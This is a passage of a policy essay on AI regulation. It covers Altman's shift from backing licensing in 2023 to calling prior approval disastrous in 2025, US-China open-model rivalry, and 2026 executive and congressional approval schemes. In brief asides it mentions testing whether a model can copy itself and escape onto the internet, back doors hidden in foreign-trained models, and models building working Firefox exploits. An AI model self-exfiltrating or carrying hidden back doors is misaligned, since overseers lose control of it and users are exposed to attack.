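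Airbnb has put a Chinese model on American servers underneath an American product, and it seems to work. This weakens Altman's argument about the stack. He told Kim that companies would increasingly design the whole system together, from chip to product, and that separating the layers "will not work that well in practice". Smith gave an example similar to Airbnb's at the hearing. He told Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada that Microsoft had banned its employees from using DeepSeek's app but had been able to take the open model and alter it to remove harmful effects.

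Altman's point about learning from users holds up better. A developer that gives its model away does not automatically see what people do with it. Airbnb's arrangement pays Alibaba nothing and, as far as the House committees found, carries little risk of Alibaba getting user data. However, the committees say that some American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

The chairmen compare switching back from Chinese models to removing the Chinese telecoms company Huawei's equipment from American networks, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. DoorDash gave a milder answer. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but a company that uses 25 families of models is not tied to any one of them. The chairmen also warn that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that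 Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would cut users off from future versions, but copies they had already downloaded would still work.

Budd had raised this danger at the hearing, worrying that developers, especially in poorer countries, would build on free Chinese models. Altman conceded that OpenAI could do more. He promised an open-source model that summer and said, "we believe" it "will be the leading model". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss to August 2025, so Altman kept to his schedule. (Strictly, it is an open-weight model. An open-source one would come with its training data and code.)

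Any lead gpt-oss had did not last. The four models Lambert's timeline lists between February and August 2026 are all Chinese. In November the House committees found that America still had no open-weight model competitive on price and performance. Eleven days after their report, Amazon released Ergo, which was about three months behind Kimi by Raschka's measure. Gpt-oss alone was not enough to get developers building on the American stack, which was Altman's stated reason for releasing it.

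### What the race is for

Senator Schatz accepted that there was a race but said "we need to understand what we are racing for". He said the goal should be for American values to prevail internationally, and that beating a commercial rival was not enough.

The witnesses defined winning the race differently, each in terms close to his or her own business. Because the goal is so loosely defined, a company can cite the race to argue for almost anything it wants. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee gave an example in a written question. OpenAI had argued that America would lose its advantage to China unless fair use broadly allowed AI companies to train on copyrighted work without permission. She asked Altman whether he was suggesting that America treat intellectual property more like China does.

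Describing AI as a race between two countries also treats everyone else as a market. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes a Swiss national model, built by a public consortium that published the training data and code along with the weights. Both groups belong to Smith's 78 percent, and they wanted to own their AI rather than choose a country to rent it from.

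Trust is one reason to care which country leads in AI. Altman asked Kim what back doors might exist in a model trained on a stack America did not trust. Microsoft's changes to DeepSeek's model suggest that users can fix some problems themselves, but the House report warns that ordinary tests may miss others.

A lead of a few months also matters, at least in cybersecurity. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. According to the House report, an American developer found Zhipu's newest model about as good at building such attacks as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Those months are valuable if defenders use the stronger model to find and repair weaknesses before anyone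 can download a similar one. The benefit doesn't depend on the world adopting American products, and Chinese users of Firefox would share it.

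## Government approval before release

Two years before he told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous, Altman had suggested something very like it to the Senate. In his opening statement to a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he said the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". He testified with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

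### The licensing plan of 2023

Altman was more definite under questioning. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, he said, "Yes. We've been calling for this." He agreed that the licensing agency should also be able to take a licence away.

Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses what rules they would make as king or queen for a day, and Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. Before deployment, models would have to pass specific safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

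Altman meant the threshold to be high. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman answered that the easiest way was to set an amount of compute, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by ability, and suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers would mostly stay outside the licensing system.

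Montgomery instead wanted rules for risky uses of AI, without a new agency. Outside the hearing, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity called the plan a "regulatory moat", because the cost of compliance would protect OpenAI from competitors. Altman's exemption for small start-ups answers only part of this objection, because a start-up would still need a licence just as it became a serious rival.

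### The answer to Cruz

Before asking his question in 2025, Cruz attacked S.B. 1047, a California bill that he said would have created "a California DMV for AI model registration". The legislature passed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, though Cruz said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to copy the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

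Altman said he thought requiring government approval before AI systems are released would be "disastrous," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript. He said that AI systems need compute, algorithms and data, and that a developer who lacks any one of them can't make the best models. He argued that if American rules restricted training data more than other countries' rules did, or kept companies from building infrastructure or the products people want, users would choose a better product from somewhere else.

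Most of this is an argument against policies other than prior approval. A country that doesn't require approval for models can still have copyright rules that restrict training data and slow permits that hold up chip factories. Only the point about products bears directly on approval, and Altman gave his evidence for it later, when Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI had an in-joke about announcing a great new thing "not available in the EU", because of the long process before it could release a model there. He said Europeans were consistently "some number of months" behind.

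OpenAI's video generator, Sora, did reach the EU late, in February 2025, almost three months after its American release. But the EU's AI Act does not require a government licence for general-purpose models, and its main duties for their developers began only in August 2025, after the hearing. Lummis blamed the EU's privacy law for limiting access to the best models. Companies were delaying products while they worked out how to comply with rules of that kind, not because they needed government approval before release.

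Altman also told Cruz he was "nervous about standards being set too early". He told Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico that a bad standard can set a technology back, and that the industry still had to discover a protocol for AI as important as HTTP, the rules browsers use to fetch web pages. He said government could adopt it afterwards. In a written answer to Cantwell, he gave a reason for officials to get involved sooner. He wrote that China had supported its companies in the bodies that set standards for 5G mobile networks, and that NIST could help American companies, especially newer ones, in the equivalent bodies for AI.

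Letting industry set standards first makes more sense for protocols than for safety tests. Every company gains when products can communicate, but a company has little reason to agree to a test its own model might fail. Altman's 2023 plan depended on safety tests, and a licensing agency can't work without them.

### Whether he changed his mind

Schatz told Altman that he did not think anyone on the committee, including the Democrats, was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No. I think some policy is good," Altman said, but as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He said people wanted to trust AI products, much as they board an aeroplane without testing its safety themselves. The comparison weakens his answer to Cruz, because regulators certify an aircraft design before airlines can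 carry passengers in it.

Altman also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that a risk-based approach was the best way to regulate AI without stifling it. He praised outside testing to Hickenlooper, who had asked only about voluntary evaluations. When Lummis asked about a patchwork of state rules, Altman said that complying with 50 different sets would be "quite bad" but that one light federal framework would be fine. In writing, he called OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute, the government body then testing advanced models, a good example of voluntary partnership. He did not name a binding rule that he wanted Congress to pass.

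In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Altman's "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" meant no regulation. He accused Altman of opposing all meaningful rules while acting as if AI had no major downside. Mowshowitz also quoted a news summary in which Altman rejected requiring developers to vet their systems, and he asked whether OpenAI planned to stop vetting its own.

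The summary was unfair to Altman, because Cruz had asked about government permission, and a developer can test its models thoroughly without it. Fortune (2023) also reported at the time of the first hearing that Altman and other executives welcomed oversight but cautioned against "overly heavy-handed rules", nearly the same phrase Cruz used. Someone can support licences for a few extremely powerful models and oppose a heavy-handed process for AI in general, so Altman's two answers don't strictly contradict each other.

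A model that must pass a test before anyone can deploy it needs prior approval, whatever the threshold. Altman could have told Cruz or Schatz that he still favoured this for the most powerful systems, but he didn't. In 2023 he wanted licensing in place for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time. By 2025 he expected AGI before January 2029, so by his own reasoning licensing had become more urgent. He came close to admitting that he had changed his mind when he spoke to Schatz about learning how the world works, and the simplest reading is that he had. As for why, Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington.

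### Congress and the states

At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or another form of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single, light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

Within days of Altman's testimony, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a clause in its budget proposal that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. Mowshowitz pointed out that the committee offered no federal rules in their place. Altman had asked for one set of rules instead of 50, but the clause would have left the country with almost none. The House passed the clause in May 2025, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

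Two large states then passed laws for frontier models, the most capable ones. California's S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties. Neither state requires approval before release. Because the two laws are much alike, the patchwork for frontier models is so far less burdensome than Altman feared. His objection is stronger for the many other state bills on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes, which differ more from one another.

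### Approval without a law

President Trump had promised a hands-off policy. On the first day of his second term, he rescinded a Biden-era order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The administration changed course after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model skilled at attacking software.

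On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how its third section works. National security agencies build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They then design a framework through which a developer may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to be covered. For covered models, the government gets access up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

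Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two most advanced models Anthropic had released. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, the version open to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone and restored them on 1 July. A ban on foreigners can lead a company to withdraw a model from everyone because, under the "deemed export" doctrine, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it, and a company running a public chatbot can't easily check its users' citizenship.

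The legal basis was shaky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export law a strained fit and notes that Biden's diffusion rule would have created the control category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", whose names it shared with officials. Altman posted that this was "bad news" and that OpenAI was working to reach general availability as fast as it could. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. This chronology comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and written by Adam Conner, who runs its technology policy work.

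Conner argues that a programme is voluntary in name only when companies have just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI described what the government wanted as a request, and nothing public shows what would have happened if it had refused. Still, Conner's inference is reasonable, and people with different politics share it. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, the author says he argued when Trump signed the order that it really created an involuntary approval regime, and that events have proved him correct.

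The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders still did not know: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release the framework. Conner warns that without published criteria, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election.

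Few of the critics object to all government review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing system, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the release. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order has the parts of a workable system but faults it for leaving participation voluntary. By the end of June, some people in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

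### The bills in Congress

Congress may still replace this arrangement with a law. The newsletter Transformer compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them.

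Schiff's bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approves it, whereas a power to block lets them release it unless the government steps in. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would give the government that power to block but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is stricter in other ways. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

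Of the three bills, Schiff's is the closest to both what Altman described in 2023 and what he called disastrous in 2025. All three leave stronger state laws in force, so none would create the single national set of rules he asked for.

### How much harm approval did

Altman predicted that prior approval would be disastrous for winning the race with China. In 2026 two American companies had to wait for the government, Anthropic for 19 days and OpenAI for 12. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win. These delays were too short to do that. Twelve days is about an eighth of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September.

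Even the full 30 days would not have to be fatal. If only American models wait, and their developers keep working in the meantime, the gap that users see shrinks once by the length of the wait:

93 − 30 = 63 days.

A 30-day review would shorten the American lead by 30 days in total, because every model would come out a month late and the spacing between releases would stay the same. The loss could grow if developers need feedback from users to build the next model, as Altman's argument about products implies. It could also be smaller, because a review can run alongside a company's own testing. Altman told the senators in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so a month of government access during that time need not have delayed the release. Companies now release models every few months, which leaves less time for a review to overlap with testing.

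China's experience also counts against his prediction. Since August 2023 its government has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of their American competitors. That system is narrower than the one Cruz described, because it mostly concerns political content and doesn't apply to services offered only abroad. But China's record suggests that a country can require some form of approval and still compete.

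None of this proves that licensing would be harmless. The government held back three models for less than three weeks each, but a permanent agency with a backlog could take far longer. The episode also didn't test the kind of licensing Altman proposed in 2023, with a known threshold, set tests and outside auditors. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Defense Department at the time, so its treatment may reflect that dispute more than the approval process. And because the government's tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented any cyberattacks, so they can't weigh that benefit against the drawbacks.

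The clearest harm was to foreign customers, who lost access to Fable without notice. Smith had warned that the chip caps made America look unreliable, and switching off a model does the same. A licensing law with published rules and deadlines would at least let those customers know, before buying a service, whether Washington might switch it off.
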